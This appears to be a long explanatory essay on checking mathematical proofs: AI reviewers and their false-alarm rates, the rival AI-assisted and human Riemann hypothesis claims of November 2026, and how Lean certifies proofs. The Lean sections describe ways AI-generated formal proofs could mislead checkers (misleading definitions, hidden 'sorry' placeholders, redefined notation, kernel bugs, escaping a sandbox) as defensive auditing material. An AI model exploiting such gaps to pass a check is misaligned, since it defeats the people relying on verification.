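In other cases the theorem itself is false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a paper around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to its main result. Voevodsky still believed the result until the autumn of 2013. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, a list of his work, now states that the main theorem is false and that the error is probably in Lemma 3.4. False results can also spread. Two papers in Lamport's sample contained false theorems because they relied on papers that Bergman had found to be wrong.

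Such errors are easy to miss. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false intermediate claim, every later step can be valid while the proof as a whole is unsound. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before won't find anything wrong after that claim.

Voevodsky said the error in his lemma went unnoticed because a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Reputation mattered in the other case too. Simpson could not point to the faulty step. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge its well-known authors.

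By then he was planning work that was even harder to check, and he wondered who would catch his mistakes. He decided that the only real long-term solution was to have computers check mathematical reasoning. Around 2000 he could find no practical proof assistant, so he later developed univalent foundations, a new basis for mathematics designed to let people write arguments that a computer can check. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant for his own mathematics and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

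### What AI reviewers find

Voevodsky wanted programs that check formal proofs. Language models can also review informal proofs. This is less rigorous, but nobody has to formalize the proof first. A user can ask a model for counterexamples to the theorems, as the MathArena group did, or for a list of the steps that do not follow.

Language models are well suited to finding counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, discussing a blog post by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, explains that a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object that one can search for by repeated guessing. A counterexample is also usually easy to confirm. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, says that checking an explanation of why a lemma fails for n = 2 takes a few minutes,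 whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, reviews each segment separately and merges the reports. The team tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single prompt to the same model found 16. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single prompt missed a false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample to it, which invalidated the main theorem.

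That test counted the known errors that the tool found, but not its false alarms. A trial at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives some evidence about false alarms. Of the 124 authors who answered a survey, 11.6 percent said the tool had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. This is useful because referees rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions completely. But only 55.8 percent said the comments were mostly or entirely factual, and a common complaint was that the tool had marked a correct argument as invalid.

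Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also adds false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical error in each run. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 comments to find one that matters. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a system that rejects a proof if any run objects, so extra runs can add objections but not remove them.

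A useful test therefore has to limit false alarms as well as count errors found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports such tests of OSVerify, a system Liu works on. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real. The tests allowed at most 5 percent of correct proofs to be rejected. One set contained 94 attempts at research-level problems, 59 of them wrong. The developers deliberately used a weak model. When they simply asked it for a verdict, it could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. A vote among 16 answers caught 35.9 percent of the wrong proofs, OSVerify caught 58 percent, and a version with extra training caught 62.3 percent.

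Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is a problem if major errors are rare. Suppose a journal ran the best of these versions on 1,000 papers, 60 of which had a major error, roughly the rate in Gehrunger's earlier group. That version would catch about 37 of the 60 and wrongly reject about 47 of the other 940, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. A stronger model should do better, but somebody still has to check each objection.

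Objections from stronger models seem to hold up better. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts examined 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong, and confirmed the error in 26. The other three were false alarms because the judge had compared the proofs with a more extensive human one and objected to a missing case that the statement didn't require. Castillo-Ramirez checked a few dozen published papers with AI and got five objections, all correct. One was to Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in which a co-author had found the same mistake a few months earlier. Neither result shows how many errors the models missed.

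Researchers often estimate what share of errors AI can find by planting errors in papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, cites a similar test by another group whose best system found 71.6 percent. Such figures may be too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that errors invented by a language model may be the kind that language models detect easily. Barkallah and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 109 errors from 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected them. Their false-alarm count is only an upper limit, though, because an objection that matches no known error may still point to a real error that nobody has reported.

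### Shared blind spots

Asking several models helps only if they miss different errors. In the Google test, the single request missed 45 percent of errors. If three models each missed that share independently, together they would miss only about 9 percent. But if they all had trouble with the same steps, they could together miss as much as 45 percent.

There is evidence that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and found more agreement among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge, even when they came from different vendors. These results come from multiple-choice questions and from grading against set criteria, so the effect may be larger or smaller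 for proofs.

In a case Liu describes, Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, even though it was running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The twelve rounds were clearly not independent confirmations that the draft was correct, and the method of checking seems to have mattered more here than the strength of the model.

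In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically as well. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation. Models can share blind spots, as can human referees with similar training.

### Should AI checks become routine?

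The case for AI checking is strong. AI can check the familiar-looking passages that referees tend to skip, which is where Voevodsky's error survived. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper, and nobody has to supervise it. Liu also reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

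Gehrunger recommends that authors run a check before posting a paper. Castillo-Ramirez would go further and have journals offer one at submission, with referees examining any concrete objections. People would still make the decision, and referees would have specific places to look. Castillo-Ramirez would also like each published paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

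A referee can check a counterexample in minutes, but a vague claim that some step is unjustified could take an afternoon, and a paper might come with dozens of them. An author who understands the proof should probably deal with these claims before the referee does.

An AI report that finds no errors could also do harm if a busy referee read less because of it. Castillo-Ramirez stresses that a paper may still be wrong when the AI finds nothing. Idrissi worries especially about passages where an extra assumption slips in or where an author applies a theorem outside its proper setting, and thinks polished writing can make such gaps harder to notice.

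Confidentiality is another problem, because an author who uses a commercial model sends an unpublished draft to a company that may be working on the same problem. According to Liu, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. Liu does not connect this with AI reviewing, but it may make authors reluctant to upload their drafts. Universities could keep drafts private by running an open model on their own machines, though it would probably check proofs less well.

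Idrissi accepts that mathematicians should change their practices if reliable evidence shows that a system makes fewer mistakes than people on some task. But a system may perform differently after an update or in another subject, so Idrissi wants independent audits to continue. A journal could do this by sending some papers to referees without the AI report, then comparing what the referees and the AI found.

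## Why was a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis released before its checking was finished?

Alessandro Masullo's draft on the generalized Riemann hypothesis became public on 20 November 2026, a year earlier than he and Conrad had planned. It came out early because Alpöge announced his proof that morning, and the draft's supporters thought that waiting would be worse. Within hours, people using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Gehrunger recommends that authors run an AI check before they post a paper.

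### The draft

Masullo finished his doctorate under Conrad in 2019, according to *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) by the mathematics blogger Persiflage. He says the work took 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), so he probably began it as a student. The result is a 940-page manuscript called *The Music of the Primes*.

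*黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, outlines Masullo's argument. The first six chapters, more than 300 pages, build on John Tate's doctoral thesis, which rewrote the zeta function in terms of integrals so that mathematicians could study primes with calculus. André Weil's explicit formula then gives an equation with the primes on one side and the function's zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes turned this into a trace formula, an infinite-dimensional version of adding up the diagonal entries of a matrix, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend it to all primes by splitting the calculation up prime by prime and arguing that all but finitely many pieces contribute nothing, which leaves the case Connes had already worked out.

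The last step is the unusual one. Every zero contributes to Weil's formula, wherever it lies, but Masullo measures the size of functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line with real part ½ show up. He can make the strip as narrow as he likes, and he concludes that no zeros lie to the right of the line. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left. An experienced referee would probably check this step early, because so much depends on it.

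Conrad had given extensive feedback, which Masullo was still working into the text. The plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, polish the writing, show the proof to enough people and then announce it.

Some mathematicians doubted that the proof would succeed. Persiflage recalls rumors from around 2017 that Masullo was claiming to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis and several other major conjectures, but has never met him and warns readers to treat this with great caution. Conrad's months of reading are better evidence than the rumors, but he was one reader and had supervised the author.

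There had also been a warning that time might be short, since AI systems were getting close to Masullo's problem six weeks before one of them solved it. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, nearly all produced from a simple prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros away from the edge of the region where they could lie but does not force them onto the middle line.

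### The morning of 20 November

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge uploaded his four-page note to his personal website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the Lean code that came with the note.

The code proves both the Riemann hypothesis, which the headlines mentioned, and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the last digits of primes. Alpöge and Masullo were therefore working on overlapping statements, and Gibbons was justified in writing that Alpöge had proved "the conjecture". If Alpöge had proved only the original hypothesis, the larger theorem would still have been Masullo's alone.

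Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge made repeated attempts with Claude, and that his own expertise played a major role in them. His timeline of the main ideas begins on 6 October. He wrote that, near the end, he could no longer keep up with Claude.

The central idea is to estimate one quantity in two ways. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026), which extends the method, describes this quantity as a determinant, which is computed from a square table. The proof bounds the determinant from above and below. The main terms of the two bounds agree, which leaves a limit on how far a weighted count of primes can stray from its expected value in one direction. That limit is enough to prove the hypothesis because, by a theorem of Edmund Landau, a zero off the line would force the count to stray too far in both directions.

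No paper came with the code. Three days later Alpöge said on X that he had been joking when he gave the length of the written version as 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the text is about 60,000 pages long. The correction makes little practical difference, because reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, would take more than 16 years. Masullo's 940 pages would take about three months at the same rate.

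At 10:18 that morning in California, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's manuscript on the blog for his algebraic geometry course. In the post, *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he explained that he was at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, of which he is president, and was about to chair a session lasting hours. He wrote that the proof was "all human, with no AI" and "so far looking good", and he hoped people would check it quickly, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

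Vakil's post doesn't mention Alpöge or Anthropic, and says only that it "now" seemed best to put out the current draft. Conrad was more explicit, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that relays his comments to Scientific American. He saw "two unpalatable options": show people an unfinished paper or watch an AI company take the credit first. This supports Gibbons's statement that the announcement prompted the release.

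EconoTimes published a story about the draft within two hours of Vakil's post. The next day the news agency IANS (2026) described a rare contest between an AI-assisted approach and human reasoning. By then the press was treating the draft as representative of human mathematics, although its supporters had considered it a year away from being ready.

### Why did Alpöge announce it that day?

Anthropic had listed on the stock market that same week. A proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics is excellent advertising for a company that sells AI models, so people suspected the two events were connected.

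Alpöge wrote that the cynical explanation was false and that he alone was responsible for not waiting longer. Quanta Magazine reports that he had the result on Monday 16 November and held it back for several days. He called the precise timing "horrible". By his account, he asked Anthropic's leadership whether he could announce the result and learned that there was a constraint to respect, which he did not describe.

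The dates partly support him. An announcement meant to raise the price of Anthropic's first share sale would have come before the sale, but he waited until after it. Anthropic also had not officially announced the result when Quanta Magazine first reported it. The unnamed constraint may have been the listing, because US securities law limits what a company can say publicly around a share sale. If so, the listing delayed the announcement. Anthropic may still have benefited commercially afterward, and only the company could show what its leadership intended.

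The listing can explain why Alpöge waited until Friday, but not why he didn't wait another six months and learn to explain the proof. He says he couldn't bear to. That is easy to believe, because he had done something similar in September, when he announced another result in a tweet with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine reported that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly.

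Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. That reply is not quite fair, since Alpöge could also have kept the proof private while he studied it, or shown it to a few specialists first. But if he had kept it secret, other mathematicians, including Masullo, would have gone on working for months on a problem that Alpöge knew to be solved.

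### What happened to Masullo's draft

About eight hours after posting the manuscript, Vakil added an update, which Torres (2026) quotes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: "Several people have contacted me to report problems in the proposed proof." They had found these problems with the help of different AI models. According to IANS, Vakil said the issues would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

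It is hard to know how serious the problems are. Several people sent Persiflage similar AI analyses, but Persiflage gives them little weight on their own because ChatGPT often presents an easily fixable error as a serious one. The fact that several models reported problems doesn't add much either, since they may share blind spots. But a 940-page manuscript that few people have read will almost certainly contain real gaps, and a single gap that Masullo can't fill would invalidate the proof.

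Number 10 reported that by 23 November Conrad was describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", which had to be finished before experts could judge whether the method worked. His description was much more cautious than Vakil's hope of filling small gaps, but it doesn't show that the AI reports had exposed a fatal flaw, because part of the revision was already under way on 20 November. If experts can't yet judge the method, then Vakil released a very detailed proposed strategy, and calling it a proof was premature.

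The manuscript was still a draft under revision in early December, and Gibbons calls it a "proposed proof" in her article of 3 December. By contrast, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November.

Alpöge's success does not confirm Masullo's argument, because a true theorem can have a bad proof, as Kempe's paper on map coloring showed. It even makes Masullo's draft slightly harder to test, because nobody can now hope to refute the draft by finding a zero off the critical line. Readers have to find a faulty step or satisfy themselves that there isn't one.

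The draft could still matter a great deal because, if its method works, it would give mathematicians a proof that people can read, by a completely different route. Persiflage says Masullo would deserve praise for that.

### What early release cost and what it gained

Alpöge gained a great deal by releasing his proof at once, because others could check, explain and extend it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had finished checking the code by 21 November. That day he posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with Claude and two other AI systems, and he expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide is incomplete, since it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, but it gives readers something to work on. Rubinstein also lists a shortened version of the Lean proof from 25 November, and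 the GitHub user lsernau offers a short Lean proof of the generalized hypothesis in *grh-lean*. On 29 November Axiom Math extended the method to a further family of zeta functions. Hardly any of this work, which took nine days, could have happened if Alpöge had kept the code to himself.

The release also let anyone check Masullo's manuscript, which one person had been checking closely until then. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026), relaying the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar, reported on 22 November that other people were checking the draft and that some were trying to formalize it in Lean. Masullo will probably learn of any fatal flaw sooner than if the checking had stayed at Stanford.

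But releasing a proof early was harder on Masullo than on Alpöge. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that a significant proof usually takes months to check. A Lean proof can pass its check in a day, so its author risks little by publishing early, since the code is unlikely to be wrong even though it may be unreadable. The author of an informal draft risks having strangers find the errors in public. Referees normally raise their questions in private, as Katz did with Wiles. Masullo received an unknown number of objections in one day, some of them probably false alarms, while newspapers were comparing his work with a finished proof.

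Private AI checks might have spared him some of this. Readers found the reported problems within hours, so he or Conrad could presumably have found them the same way months earlier. But they may have had good reasons not to try. Masullo wanted a proof made without AI, and it would have been risky to upload an unpublished attempt at the Riemann hypothesis to a company that was itself working on famous problems.

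Persiflage mainly criticizes Vakil. Anyone may post a draft, but a post by the president of the American Mathematical Society looks like an endorsement, and Vakil's encouraged the press to set up a battle between humans and machines. Some defenders of Vakil might reply that this criticism seems only partly right, because he called the proof "proposed" and wrote that he really hoped it would work.

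 Even so, his confidence came from Conrad's reading, so a newspaper reader who trusted both men was relying on a single expert check.

### Why being first matters

Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to the first person or team to prove it. Later proofs may be shorter or more illuminating, but they rarely help a career as much. The custom is useful because it gives people a reason to publish what they know. The embarrassment of announcing a wrong proof normally discourages them from publishing too soon. An author therefore has to weigh the risk of an undiscovered error against the risk that someone else will publish first.

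Some invented numbers show how AI changes that calculation. Suppose the chance that a rival solves the problem is 0.1 percent in any given month, which may be too high for a problem that had been open since 1859. An author who spends another year checking then has about a 1 percent chance of losing the race, so the wait is worth the risk. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10 percent, the chance of losing within the year is about 72 percent. Waiting is then no longer worth the risk, even though the author cares no more about credit than before and the draft needs just as much checking.

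By the time Vakil posted the draft, it was too late for Masullo to be first, but he could still protect his independence. An unfinished argument doesn't count as a proof, even if it goes online the same day. If he had published a year later, people would have wondered whether he had borrowed ideas from Alpöge's code or used AI to fill his gaps. A public copy from 20 November shows what he had before he could have learned anything from the code.

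### AI companies or mathematicians' own rewards?

The case against the companies is that they turned mathematics into a contest. According to Scientific American, they had focused on mathematical problems for more than a year because the field's objectivity suits their goal of building superhuman intelligence. A dispute over priority had already broken out in September, when OpenAI announced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. Buckmaster also wrote that he hoped the labs would set aside their "petty posturing".

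Mathematicians were racing one another long before that, however. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture that Terence Tao gave in the summer of 2026, months before the Riemann announcement. Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being "first" to solve a problem and more on digesting existing proofs. If the profession had rewarded digesting proofs as highly as discovering them, Alpöge would have had more reason to keep working on his proof until he could explain it, and Masullo would have had less reason to fear coming second.

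Both causes were necessary. Masullo's supporters would probably have felt the same pressure if a human rival had announced a proof that morning, so the reward for priority explains why they hurried. But a human rival was very unlikely to appear that year, and one with a finished, machine-checkable proof was even less likely. The companies' models made a rival proof of that kind likely. The companies deserve more of the blame for how often rival proofs now appear at nearly the same time, while mathematicians are responsible for how much the person who comes second loses.

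Masullo's draft already had an expert reader who was willing to spend months on it, and it was not waiting behind a backlog of AI-written papers. The volume of papers therefore played no part in the early release, and more referees would not have saved him the year.

A dated record might have protected Masullo's claim without releasing the proof. In 1676 Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, and he revealed the solution two years later. Masullo could have published a digital fingerprint of his manuscript, a short code computed from the file. He could later have used it to prove that he had written every word by 20 November, and Conrad could have gone on checking in private. This would have kept the unfinished draft out of the newspapers, although it would not have put Masullo's name in them next to Alpöge's.

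## What does a computer check of a proof establish, and what is left to people?

On 21 November 2026, a day after Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean that nobody had read, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library declared the proof correct. They could do so because Lean checks a proof without anyone having to read it. Somebody still has to read the theorem and make sure the checking program works.

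### How Lean checks a proof

In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and many languages reject a program that tries to multiply a number by text. Lean uses the same mechanism for mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression in Lean's language, called a term, that has that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

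Here is a very short theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := rfl
```

This theorem, named `two_eq_two`, states that 2 equals 2, and its proof is `rfl`. The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves that a thing equals itself. If the statement were 2 = 3, `rfl` would have the wrong type and Lean would report an error.

Many theorems have the form "if P, then Q". In Lean, a proof of such a theorem is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. If `h` is a proof that P implies Q, and `p` is a proof of P, then `h p` is a proof of Q. This is the step in Hilbert's definition that derives Aᵢ from Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Giving `h` a proof of anything other than P is a type error, like multiplying a number by text.

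The theorem about odd numbers looks like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: "Let m and n be natural numbers. If m is odd and n is odd, then m + n is even." The rest is the proof: "Since m is odd, take a number a with m = 2a + 1. Since n is odd, take a number b with n = 2b + 1. Then m + n = 2(a + b + 1), by arithmetic."

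The last word, `omega`, is a tactic, a program that searches for part of a proof. Here it finds the arithmetic steps that took up most of the eleven-line version. Tactics can be complicated, but nobody has to trust them, because they only produce a term that the kernel then checks. The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. It works out the type of each piece of the finished term by fixed rules and rejects the proof if anything doesn't fit.

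Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's rules come from a version of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903, after finding that the set of all sets that don't contain themselves leads to a contradiction. In type theory, writing down such a set is a grammatical mistake. Hales also cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates ordinary set theory into this kind of logic, and translates a version of the logic back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A mathematician comfortable with set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

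Lean proofs normally use at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. `Classical.choice` lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Most mathematicians use all three without comment. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom its proof relies on, directly or through a chain of lemmas.

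The list of axioms also exposes unfinished proofs. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that anyone can "prove" a statement in Lean by writing `sorry` where the proof should go. This is a placeholder for a proof to be written later, and Lean accepts it for any statement, true or false. Lean gives a warning, and the list then includes `sorryAx`. The list would also reveal an axiom that someone had invented, such as 2 = 3.

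### A correct check of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose that someone writing it in Lean defines "prime" by mistake as any whole number that is at least 1:

```
def MyPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ≤ p

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q, MyPrime p ∧ MyPrime q ∧ n = p + q :=
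  ⟨1, n - 1, Nat.le_refl 1, by show 1 ≤ n - 1; omega, by omega⟩
```

The theorem now reads: "Let n be an even number greater than 2. Then there are two primes p and q with n = p + q." The proof takes p = 1 and q = n − 1, so 10 becomes 1 + 9. Lean correctly accepts this proof because the theorem is true of the numbers that `MyPrime` describes. The kernel cannot check whether `MyPrime` matches what the author meant by "prime".

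A careful reader might notice that the proof never uses the assumption that n is even. The real conjecture is false for some odd numbers, such as 11, so any proof of it must use that assumption. But the definition could easily be in a different file from the theorem, among thousands of others, and the theorem looks fine by itself.

Sonny tested this kind of trick in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny Lean files, all of which compiled. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counted as a prime. Three of the files had misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, so only a person who read the definitions could catch them. Checking the list of axioms exposed two others.

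### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has promoted Lean for years. On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, he published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Rute (2025) had already raised similar worries in *Checking large AI generated projects*, pointing out that the usual checks left open whether the statement was correct and whether the AI had exploited a bug in Lean. When the maintainers certified Alpöge's proof, they answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

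Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician says it means. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement will compile. The mistake in the Goldbach example is more dangerous because it makes the statement easier to prove.

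For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean proofs build. With the variables renamed and the conditions joined by arrows, it is:

```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
  (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of z is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1 that has no mathematical significance, and the condition ensures that this value doesn't matter. A reader should also check that 1 / 2 means a half, since dividing 1 by 2 as natural numbers in Lean gives 0. Here it is a half, because the real part of z is a real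 number.

A reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` means. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the theory of the zeta function and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that infinitely many primes end in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9, and more generally that every sequence of whole numbers with equal steps contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor greater than 1. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that work. They published the work more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof.

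The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's question by pointing to this definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. Later work adds some evidence. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

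The formal statements of other theorems are much harder to read. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib because Mathlib doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom had recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

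He thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should compile. But if a definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example, so a proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

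### Does the code compile?

Compiling means that Lean turns all the files into terms and has the kernel check them. Compiling a stranger's code can be risky because Lean is a full programming language, so a file could contain instructions to delete everything on the computer. Buzzard therefore runs AI-generated code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine.

Checking a large proof also requires a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof, his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

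Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the announcement. By the next day dozens of people had done the same, and according to the certification, they all obtained the same proof file. This makes it very unlikely that a fault in one computer or an altered copy produced the result.

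Successful compilation isn't enough by itself, since the false "prime" example compiles too. But without it there is no formal proof to discuss.

### Does the code prove that statement?

The last of Alpöge's files contains a theorem called `riemannHypothesis`, which appears to prove Mathlib's statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the entire claim. One states four generalized versions, and the other proves all five theorems by citing the remaining 175,185 files. Lean lets users define their own symbols, so something in those remaining files could make a much easier statement look exactly like the Riemann hypothesis on the screen.

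A tool called comparator guards against this. Henrik Böving developed it at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). The user writes a short challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves the same statement, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also lists comparator's assumptions, including a correct kernel and a sandbox that the submitted code can't escape.

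For Alpöge's proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, `con-leche --compare`, both showed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. All five theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry`.

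Asking Buzzard's question can also catch ordinary problems. In about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed so.

Some intermediate definitions in such a long proof may be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies them. For example, Lean would accept the theorem that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true but useless because there are no such primes. To apply it, a later step would have to supply an even prime greater than 2, and the kernel would reject that step without one. The opposite mistake is a condition that everything satisfies, which is easy to prove but gives later steps nothing substantial to use.

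If there are vacuous definitions in the middle of Alpöge's code, they do not affect the final theorem, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step that leads to it. But such definitions would make the proof harder for people to understand, because a lemma could have the name of a famous theorem and prove very little of it.

A formal proof can likewise differ from the informal proof it accompanies. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that a successful Lean check may show nothing about the written argument. They found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations did not correspond to the written proof. When the two differ, the written proof can be wrong even if the Lean code proves the theorem. This problem did not arise for Alpöge's proof because he published no written version.

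### Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

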